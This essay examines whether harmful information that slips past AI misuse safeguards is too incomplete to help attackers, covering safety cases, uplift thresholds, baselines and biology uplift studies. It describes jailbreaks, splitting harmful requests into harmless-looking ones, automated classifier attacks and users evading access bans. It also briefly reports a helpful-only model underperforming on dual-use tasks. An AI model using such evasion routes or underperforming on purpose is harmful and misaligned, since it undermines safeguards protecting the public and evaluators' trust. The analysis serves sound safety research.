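# Arguing that what slips past AI safeguards is too incomplete to be useful

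## What does the claim say, and what has to be true for it to hold?

Companies that build the most capable AI models try to stop people from using them to cause mass harm, such as by making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. They train the models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run filters on what users type and what the models answer. Some dangerous information gets through anyway. Anthropic switched on new filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it conceded that "no classifier is perfect" and that testers had already found a few ways past the filters.

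A developer in that position can still argue that the model is safe to release by claiming that whatever gets through is too partial, too degraded or too commonplace to help anyone do serious harm. Anthropic made a version of this claim in the same document, saying that a trick for getting past the protections is "unlikely to uplift a threat actor" if it also removes much of the model's capability. That may often be true, but it is hard to establish, because whether an incomplete answer is useless depends on what a particular person can do with it.

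### The basic terms

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the format in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and carmakers and health services later took it up. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an argument, evidence, an objective and a scope. The scope states the conditions under which the argument is valid. The objective has to be an outcome ("the system is safe enough"), so it is not enough for a developer to show that it used the best available tests. A developer who reports that its filters blocked nearly all test prompts therefore still has to explain what someone could do with the answers to the prompts that got through.

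Safeguards are the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts them by what they do. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, withhold harmful answers from people who are already using the model. Classifiers are separate AI systems that block requests and answers they flag as dangerous. Access safeguards, such as account bans, keep dangerous users out. Maintenance safeguards keep these defences working as attackers adapt.

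In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Testers often go further and use a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards and answers everything, to see what full help would look like.

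A leak is harmful information that a user obtains despite the safeguards, usually through a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past them. The most worrying sort is a universal jailbreak, which works across most harmful requests in a domain. Definitions of "universal" differ on whether the answers must be as good as those from an unrestricted model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) requires that the jailbreak produce the same answer that unrestricted access would. Anthropic uses the term for any systematic strategy that reliably beats the protections, and adds "highly effective" when the answers keep their quality. The claim about useless leaks concerns cases where an attacker gets past the safeguards but gets something worse than the full answer.

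Uplift is how much a model increases a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with a baseline of the tools and information they would have without it. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its new measures targeted help that is "additive to what is already possible without large language models". The uplift from a leak depends on who receives it, so developers start from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. They also need a usefulness threshold, the amount of help below which they treat a leak as unimportant.

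### Where the claim fits among a developer's other arguments

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of safety case against misuse. In an inability case, the developer tests the model on tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones and concludes from its poor performance that it could not help much even without safeguards. A mitigation-based case applies when the developer finds that the model could help. The developer then has to show that its safeguards keep that help from people who would misuse it.

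Developers of the strongest models can no longer argue that their models are unable to help, at least with known weapons. In the 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic therefore has to base its case for releasing the public version, Fable 5.1, on that version's safeguards.

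The strongest argument a developer can make about its safeguards is that nothing leaks. Shah and colleagues doubt that training alone can achieve this. They cite image recognition, where researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on resisting trick inputs, yet anyone with full access to a system can still fool it easily. A more modest argument is that leaks are rare or hard to get, so an attacker would spend more time looking for a jailbreak than the answers would save. Clymer and colleagues build their example largely on this reasoning. A developer can also argue that it closes leaks too quickly for anyone to finish a long project with them.

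Making answers laborious to extract and fixing jailbreaks quickly both help less when an attacker needs only a few answers, because those take less time to get and the fix may come too late. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak against its upgraded classifiers, but admitted that the jailbreaks it had found privately took longer to fix than it had hoped.

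The claim about useless leaks applies when these arguments fail. The developer accepts that an attacker got through with the resources they had, before the fix, but denies that the attacker gained much. This is an inability argument about the leaked answers rather than the model. It shares the usual weakness of inability arguments, that testers must use stand-ins for the real task. It also has a weakness of its own, because testers can switch off a model's safeguards to judge its ability, but they can judge only the leaks they managed to produce.

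### A recipe with lines missing

Suppose a full bread recipe contains ten details, and one copy is missing the oven temperature, the baking time and the tin size. It scores seven out of ten. Anyone who has baked before will hardly notice the gaps, and a beginner can take reasonable values from another bread recipe. A second copy is missing only the instruction to let the dough rise. It scores nine out of ten, but a beginner who follows it exactly will get a dense, hard loaf.

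The more complete recipe is therefore the less useful one, at least to a beginner. An experienced baker can work from either. Researchers often grade leaked answers with a rubric score, which counts how many of a list of expected details an answer contains. The score shows how many details are missing, but not which of them matter, who is reading, or what other sources the reader has. It also doesn't account for follow-up questions, such as a beginner asking the next day why the loaf was flat.

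### The five premises

Written out as an argument, the claim needs all of the following:

1. Someone has measured what leaks.
2. Someone has located the level of help that matters, and the leak falls below it.
3. The comparison with what people already have is fair.
4. Partial answers do not add up to more than the threshold.
5. All of this stays true as models, users and public knowledge change.

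The developer concludes from these five premises that the leak does not materially raise the risk of serious harm. If one premise fails, the leak may still be harmless, but the argument no longer shows it. A developer who is 90 per cent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 59 per cent sure that all five are true.

**Measurement.** Graded answers from testers at least as skilled, persistent and well equipped as the people in the threat model would support this premise. It would fail if there were a better tester or a way in that nobody had tested. Anthropic has run into both problems. In October 2026 it reported on an automated system for attacking its own biological-weapons classifiers, which it had compared with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. On the same eight questions and three generations of classifier, the automated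 system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations. It took one to two days, while the humans took weeks to months. The human results were therefore only a lower bound on how much the classifiers let through.

Anthropic disclosed the gap in coverage in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms in that period and generated around 133 million exchanges. Even thorough tests of the classifiers could not measure what got through while they were off, though this is not evidence that anyone misused the access.

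To justify the threshold, the developer needs trials or structured expert judgement that link an amount of help to a change in what people of a stated skill can do. The premise fails if nobody can establish that link, or if the threshold changes whenever a model reaches it. Shah and colleagues show that if the threshold is help that "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm, someone has to quantify "meaningfully" and decide which weapons count.

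Anthropic concedes in its February 2026 report that strong test results are hard to translate into real-world help, partly because experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and struggle to pass on in writing. If it is the main obstacle, even a complete answer leaves a novice stuck, so the threshold for useful help is high. If it is a minor obstacle, a partial answer could be enough.

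In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects developers to change or work around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act with caution when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He complains that a threshold that is flexible in either direction is a weak commitment.

A fair baseline gives people without the model the same time, skill and tools that real attackers have. If it includes material those attackers could not find or use, the leak looks smaller than it is. The baseline also depends on the date, because the tools available without the model change. Anthropic illustrated this in 2026 with a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model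 find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would count as severe. The same jailbreak now scores zero, since every scanner detects the flaw.

That scale uses the tools available at the time of assessment, whereas Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) measured harm relative to the tools attackers had in 2023. When the baseline moves with the available tools, a leak can count as less harmful over time without anyone fixing it. And if every developer uses its rivals' models as the baseline, each can truthfully report that its own leaks add little, even when the whole industry's leaks add a great deal. Anthropic tries to address this in its risk reports by rating both the "marginal" risk from its own models and the "absolute" risk if all developers had similar models and practices.

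The claim assumes that partial answers remain too incomplete to be useful even after aggregation, which means combining them across questions, sessions, accounts or sources. Tests in which people keep everything they collect over a whole project and still fall short would support this premise. A single set of fragments that are useful only when combined would refute it. Shah and colleagues list splitting a harmful request into many harmless-looking ones among the attacks that developers should test for.

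Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and infers that anyone relying on degraded answers would struggle to get useful guidance for that long. This is a reasonable argument, since errors can compound over a long project, but fragments can also accumulate. Grading answers one at a time can't show which effect is larger.

**Durability.** A developer could support this premise by repeating its tests on a fixed schedule and stating in advance which results would make it withdraw the claim. A stronger model behind the same filters, a new method of attack or a new publication could make the premise false. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are weak here. They say the AI literature treats a safety case mainly as a justification at release, while older industries maintain one from early design until they retire the system. They argue that aircraft are safe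 to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. This criticism applies especially to claims about what gets past safeguards, because nearly all the evidence for them comes from tests on a finished product. The UK AI Security Institute advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly, because new jailbreaks appear after release.

A stronger model can make the claim false even if its safeguards work as well as before. If a jailbroken model can give only half of what it knows, that half grows with each generation, and it may come to exceed what an older model could offer with no safeguards at all. The effect of new publications is harder to judge, because they add to what anyone can already find and also fill gaps in what leaks. Once every cookbook explains how long to let dough rise, a leaked recipe that contains only that instruction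 adds nothing, but one missing only that instruction can now be completed.

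## Useful to whom, and compared with what?

A developer who wants to argue that a leak is useless has to decide, before measuring anything, who would be using it and what that person could have done without it. AI companies publish both choices in their safety policies. Not all companies make the same choices, so one can dismiss a leak that another would have to count as dangerous help.

### Novices and specialists

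As with the bread recipe, a gap that stops a beginner may barely slow a specialist, who can fill it from memory or a textbook. A beginner often can't tell that anything is missing, so when the work fails, they have no obvious place to look for the fault. Tests on beginners can therefore make a leak look harmless when a specialist could use it.

The difference is wider in long projects. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a leaked fragment raises a person's chance of getting one of them right from 10 per cent to 90 per cent. A specialist who is certain of the other nine steps goes from a 10 per cent chance of finishing to a 90 per cent chance. A novice with an even chance at each of the other nine goes from about 0.02 per cent to about 0.18 per cent. Both are nine times as likely to finish as before, but the specialist has gained 80 percentage points and the novice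 less than 0.2.

This simple model treats the steps as independent, so the gain from a fragment is the improvement on one step multiplied by the chance of completing all the others. A fragment therefore helps most when someone is likely to complete the other steps but lacks that piece, and it doesn't help a specialist who already knows it.

Novices still matter, because there are many more of them. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has separate thresholds for novices and experts. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process itself once someone connects it to the right equipment.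 OpenAI associates the High threshold with more frequent terrorist attacks using known agents, and the Critical threshold with weapons that could kill millions.

An expert who wants help with a known threat falls between the two. OpenAI partly covers that case in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The lowest of the framework's three tiers includes models that give experts "minor uplift" or lower the barriers they face. One example for that tier is general information that requires expert interpretation before anyone can act on it. A leak that fits this description is harmless if a novice gets it, but an expert could supply the interpretation and use it.

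Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, also has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers known weapons and people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The second covers novel weapons and a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses the second threshold if the team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom they would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon must also be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The second threshold therefore concerns people who are nearly able to make such a weapon, because they have money and trained staff but lack one scarce kind of knowledge.

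Companies have been slower to settle what counts as help for skilled users. Anthropic added a threshold for moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025 and revised its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, according to its policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz points out that the new wording covers only models that can substitute for scarce experts. He accepts this as the main scenario but worries that the wording leaves out other routes. A model that saved a capable team several years of work, without replacing any particular specialist, might not meet the threshold.

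The evidence about skilled users is also thinner. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not reach the novel-weapons threshold. MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence and found that this conclusion depended mostly on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. A model can also greatly help skilled people without being able to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic had already written that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

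### Scientists among the users

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes five cases in which working scientists used the company's models for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic disrupted this activity between December 2025 and August 2026. The scientists had got around its ban on access from certain regions. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, and does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. The cases are therefore good evidence about who uses the models but weak evidence about weapons programmes.

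Anthropic wrote that, in tests, its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were clearly "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It therefore aimed the safeguards on those models mostly at keeping novices from recreating known weapons, and relied on the models' own limits to prevent misuse by specialists. Anthropic says it can no longer give the same assurance about today's models. It has since restricted a much wider range of biological questions on its most capable public models, such as Claude Fable 5.

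In two of the five cases, the classifiers did much of what Anthropic wanted. In one, they blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more harmful. In the other, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages on work with bird flu viruses adapted to mammals, using two of Anthropic's weakest models because the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judged the help "primarily clerical" and much smaller than a more capable model would have given. This case comes close to the claim that what slips past safeguards isn't useful, since a specialist got past the restrictions but received weaker help and gained little from it. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it worked from chat records without any view of the laboratory.

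In one of the other three cases, a customer of a reseller had the newer Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes, and met little resistance. Anthropic said this was "by design", because it had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were specialists studying new compounds. It concluded that no classifier can reliably tell a specialist's intentions from the text of such requests, and that it can safely offer the strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

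None of these answers was strictly a leak, since the filters let them through as intended. They matter here because a developer could have tested them all on beginners and found that beginners could do nothing dangerous with them, without learning what the people who asked could do.

A conventional weapons case from the same document shows that partial help can still be useful to people who have most of what they need. A group in northern Yemen, which already had the hardware and knew how to use it, used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guided rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all, and the group still got as far as test-firing a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

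Companies currently decide for themselves which of these users to plan for. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun objected that this leaves them making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

### What people could do without the model

The second choice is the baseline. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) proposed comparing a model with the most easily accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet. It argued that the internet is cluttered with contradictory and misleading material, and that a website can't help someone in real time when a complex process goes wrong. So the baseline shouldn't treat everything online as something an attacker already has. A model can sort the material and help with troubleshooting, so an answer that gets past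 the safeguards may contain only public facts and still give a person something they could not have put together alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic also use a fixed year. OpenAI's High threshold compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's current policy keeps the baseline from its 2025 safeguards report, which is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The policy gives no year for its threshold on known weapons.

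The two years between the baselines matter because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic's baseline therefore includes capable chatbots, while OpenAI's doesn't. A leaked answer that is no better than what GPT-4 could produce may add a good deal by OpenAI's standard but nothing by Anthropic's.

A baseline fixed to one year stops a leak from looking smaller as time passes, but it goes out of date. Measured against 2021, a great deal of ordinary help from a modern model counts as uplift, including help that anyone can now get free from many other sources. A 2021 baseline is therefore not very informative for deciding whether to block a particular answer. A baseline of today's public tools, like the one in Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, fits that decision better.

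Today's tools include other companies' models, and here developers have been more careful. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. Anthropic says it will keep at least its existing level of protection against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists this among the company's unilateral commitments.

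### Where the law draws the line

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The definition covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One of the listed routes is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Information too incomplete to contribute meaningfully to harm on that scale could still contribute to a catastrophe as California defines it.

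The legislature excluded risks from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model of the kind the law regulates). The baseline is therefore today's public knowledge, and a developer can cite a textbook, but not another company's chatbot, to show that a leak falls outside the definition. That baseline can change, because information can fall outside the definition as soon as it is published.

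The scope of the exclusion depends largely on what "substantially similar form" means. The exclusion plainly applies if a model repeats a passage from a published paper. It is less clear whether it applies when a model gathers facts from forty papers, discards the wrong ones and arranges the rest for a particular reader. When a model works out why someone's own attempt failed, there may be no public equivalent at all. On a narrow reading, the exclusion therefore protects developers if their models leak facts, but not if the models leak guidance.

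The European Union takes a different approach in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess several risks, including the risk of enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. OpenAI uses almost the same wording in its framework: a model may create this risk by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. Lower barriers mostly concern novices, while greater impact can come from people who are already capable. The Code's description doesn't set a baseline year or exclude public information, so a signatory has to choose a baseline and defend it.

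### Five small steps

When each model is compared only with the one before it, a large total increase can look like a series of small ones. Suppose five models are released in turn, each 20 per cent more useful to an attacker than what came before. Each developer can truthfully report a 20 per cent increase, but the fifth model is about two and a half times as useful as what attackers had before the first release, since 1.2 to the fifth power is about 2.49. The fifth model also adds about twice as much help in absolute terms as the first did.

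If the developers had agreed that any increase above 25 per cent was unacceptable, all five models would have passed against the rising baseline, although the second would have failed against a fixed one. Nobody can measure usefulness to an attacker this precisely, and real progress is less regular. But the problem arises whenever increases accumulate and the baseline rises with them.

The usual reply is that withholding freely available information protects nobody, because an attacker who is refused goes elsewhere, while a student or a vaccine researcher loses a useful answer. The chikungunya case gives this some support. The request came from a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers, and its developers had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, so refusal by one company may have changed little besides where the question went.

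Yet the platform's operators went to great trouble to keep using Claude. Anthropic banned their accounts in May 2026, and they were back within days. They would have had little reason to return if the alternatives had been just as good. Free availability can also be temporary when the alternative is another company's model, because that company may fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Availability lasts much longer when the alternative is a published paper or a model whose files anyone can download and keep.

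The reply is a good argument about a single safeguard, because if the same help really is easy to get elsewhere, blocking it achieves little and a developer can reasonably spend its effort on something else. But it is a poor argument that the resulting level of risk is acceptable, since all five developers in the example could make it and attackers would still have two and a half times as much help. OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its safeguards don't fully solve this problem. A company that must stay more protective than its least careful rival can still weaken its safeguards when that rival does, and it can judge each change harmless to overall risk if it compares the risk only with the level left by the previous change.

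A fixed baseline shows how far total risk has risen, and a current one shows what blocking a particular answer would achieve. Anthropic rates both marginal and absolute risk. If the comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

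## How are uplift studies designed, and what have they found?

In an uplift study, researchers give one group an AI model and the internet, give a control group only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. Many of these studies use models with their safeguards off, so they measure the effect of full help. Measuring the effect of the help that gets through a jailbreak requires separate trials. But if people with full help do hardly better than the control group, they should gain even less from the degraded help that a jailbreak provides.

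Two studies from February 2026 seem to conflict. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found that beginners with AI models were no more likely than beginners with only the internet to complete a sequence of laboratory tasks. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems. Much of the contrast comes from how the researchers designed the studies.

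### People and tools

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 beginners around Boston, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They were not typical of the public. About four in five were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and those who took a reasoning test scored about one standard deviation above average. In the internet-only group, people with higher reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells, so the trial probably overstates what an average beginner could do, with or without AI. It is harder to guess how the choice of participants affected the measured uplift, because the researchers saw no sign that the models helped stronger or weaker reasoners more.

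A trial on beginners can also miss help that only a trained person could use. Anthropic's recent trials mostly use biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience, though such people need less help with the basics.

Restricting what the control group can use tends to increase measured uplift. Both February studies barred control participants from AI tools, including the AI summaries that search engines now display. Hong and colleagues also blocked email and messaging, and let people read online forums but not post on them. A real attacker without AI could ask a question on a forum or phone a friend, so this control group had less help available than a real attacker would. Without chatbots, its resources were also closer to OpenAI's 2021 baseline than to what people can use today. Control participants who break the rules and use AI tend to reduce measured uplift. Four of the 76 people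 in Hong and colleagues' internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

Leaving safeguards on during a study lowers the measured effect of a model's knowledge, because they block some of its help. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers off, which differs from using helpful-only models because refusal training could still apply. Even a helpful-only model may withhold a little help. Anthropic noticed in June 2026 that its helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5 sometimes considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks (dual-use means useful for both good and harmful ends), but it did not think this significantly affected its conclusions.

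Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on. In their most quoted finding on the subject, they wrote that 89.6 per cent of participants with models reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information. But the figure covers everyone whose written responses gave no indication of difficulty, which would include people who got past a refusal without mentioning it and people who never met one. It suggests that safeguards rarely got in the way of these tasks, but it doesn't show that nine in ten beginners can defeat them.

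### The task, the time and the practice

The biggest design choice in an uplift study is whether participants write a plan or do the work itself. A plan takes days to produce, and experts can grade it without anyone carrying it out, but they may give full marks to a step that the participant could not perform. Scores for written plans therefore tend to overstate what participants could achieve.

Laboratory trials also leave out parts of a real attempt. Hong and colleagues gave all participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials to choose from, and split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to buy anything, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. This makes success easier than it would be for a real attacker. The omissions could bias the measured uplift in either direction, because a model might have helped with the missing parts or been useless for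 them.

Short trials usually favour the group with AI, because people with a model can find in minutes what would take hours of searching. In Hong and colleagues' trial, half of the people with models had grown cells by day 31, and half of the internet group by day 45. If the trial had ended between those dates, the head start would have looked like a difference in ability. But the trial's eight weeks can also be too short. Participants worked four hours a day and were not allowed to study at home, while a determined attacker could keep going for months, and the benefit of a model's help with early steps might appear only later.

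Uplift looks smaller when participants have little practice with AI. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of general training in using models before assigning them to groups. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, wrote in a commentary for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. For example, 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model find the fault.

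The effect of pay is less clear. Most of the people who did Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers. The control group therefore had little reason to cheat, but also little reason to spend another tedious hour searching. This could exaggerate the advantage of a model that answers at once, because a committed attacker would search for longer. Hong and colleagues also paid by the hour, but added a bonus for completing the study protocol.

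### Grading and numbers

Participants inevitably know whether they have an AI model. Those in the control group may try less hard because they know they lack one, which would inflate the measured uplift.

Researchers can at least keep graders from knowing which group each result came from. In the laboratory trial, two couriers collected the samples, staff mixed those from both groups, and instruments measured most of the results. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task because of practical limits on the materials they had supplied. They did not yet know who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either.

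Blind grading is harder when the outcome is text. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from people with access to models were about 38 words longer on average and more often set out the reasoning as a list of steps. An expert grading written plans could probably guess which ones a model had helped with. Those plans might get higher marks if they look thorough, or lower marks if the grader is suspicious.

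Small samples make results easy to misread in either direction. A small trial often misses a real effect, and people then repeat "no significant difference" as "no difference". When a small trial does find a significant effect, the estimate is often too large, because only a large estimate could have reached significance. Before February 2026, the published studies of hands-on laboratory work had at most about ten participants. One was a 2024 Anthropic pilot that tested eight people on basic procedures. The pilot found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet.

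### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group. The model group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at first including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. From June to August 2025, participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The researchers registered the design in advance. Their main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

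Four people in the model group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The model group did slightly worse, which is the opposite of uplift, but the gap means very little because two more successes in that group would have reversed it.

The model group usually did a little better on single tasks. The table gives Hong and colleagues' results for everyone they assigned to a group, counting dropouts as failures. A ratio above 1 means the model group did better.

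| Outcome | Difference in success rate (percentage points) | Ratio of success rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | +4.2 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | +13.6 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | −2.8 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus (core) | +6.3 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
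| Measuring RNA | +3.8 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, with 68.8 per cent succeeding in the model group and 55.3 per cent in the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference on that task was significant, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent. This suggests the model may have helped, but people who stay to the end are no longer a random sample.

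Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true effect lies between a reduction of about a quarter and an increase of about 160 per cent. The probability of any benefit was 85.5 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished the harder tasks, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses far more of the data.

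The researchers also tracked how far people got through 22 steps across four of the tasks. More people in the model group than in the other group reached each step except the last one in assembling DNA. The estimated probability that models helped people advance ranged from 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task. So the models seem to have helped beginners start and continue, without clearly helping them finish within eight weeks.

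The null result on the main outcome is weak evidence that models make no difference. Before the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of about 19 per cent with the internet and 40 per cent with models. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent for the same two groups. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial would need at least 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance.

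It is better evidence against very large effects. If mid-2025 models had made beginners five times as likely to succeed at such tasks, the pooled results would almost certainly have looked different. Righetti reports in his METR commentary that several people lowered their estimates of current risk after seeing the results.

### Four times as accurate, at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 beginners on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without scientific backgrounds worked through many written questions over two months, alternating between having access to AI models and having only the internet, so each served as their own control. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and programming experience, and typically did one long computing task each, with or without models. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with access to models could use several and check one against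 another.

Beginners' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without models to just over 17 per cent with them, which is about three and a half times as high. The headline figure, that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without models. The effect is large, much larger than anything in the laboratory trial, but beginners with models still got more than four in five questions wrong.

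The gain varied a lot between problem sets. On one virology test the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, and on a test about human pathogens from 0.10 to 0.41. On both tests, beginners with models beat the experts' average. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison is less impressive if the beginners took longer.

On one long virology task, the models made no detectable difference. People with only the internet scored 0.58, and people with models scored 0.53. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect this meant participants only had to read the right source rather than find it. Other problems included a section of the instructions that the researchers accidentally left out and some refusals by the models. Still, their explanation fits the earlier point that much of a model's help comes from finding and sorting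 public information.

### How both results can be true

Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, while Hong and colleagues counted finished laboratory work, which requires more than a correct answer.

Suppose that success at a task requires the right instructions and the skill to follow them. In one afternoon, a beginner with the internet has a 20 per cent chance of finding the right instructions and a beginner with a model has an 80 per cent chance, so a knowledge test that afternoon would show a fourfold gain. If both instead have eight weeks and as many attempts as they like, the beginner with the internet keeps reading, learns from failures and reaches 75 per cent, while the one with the model reaches 90 per cent. If each then has a 30 per cent chance of carrying out the instructions properly, their chances of success are 22.5 and 27 per cent. The gain for the same people using the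 same model has shrunk from four times to 1.2 times.

Some of the laboratory results are consistent with this. People in the model group submitted their first request for DNA-assembly materials sooner than people in the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. The models often gave users wrong sequences or recommended the wrong supplies, and a single bad choice of materials can stop an entire laboratory task.

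Both studies also suggest that beginners don't get the most out of a model. On most of the problem sets where Zhang and colleagues could make the comparison, the best model working alone beat beginners who had models to help them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 0.49, while people with models averaged 0.25. An uplift study measures only what its participants managed to get from a model, so a more skilled user of the same model could get more out of what slips past safeguards than the study's results suggest.

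### From plans to protocols

RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI published early studies of written plans in January 2024. RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without chatbots. The chatbots had their safeguards on and often refused to help. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a less restricted version of GPT-4, and found small improvements that chance could explain. Both studies tested models that are now very old.

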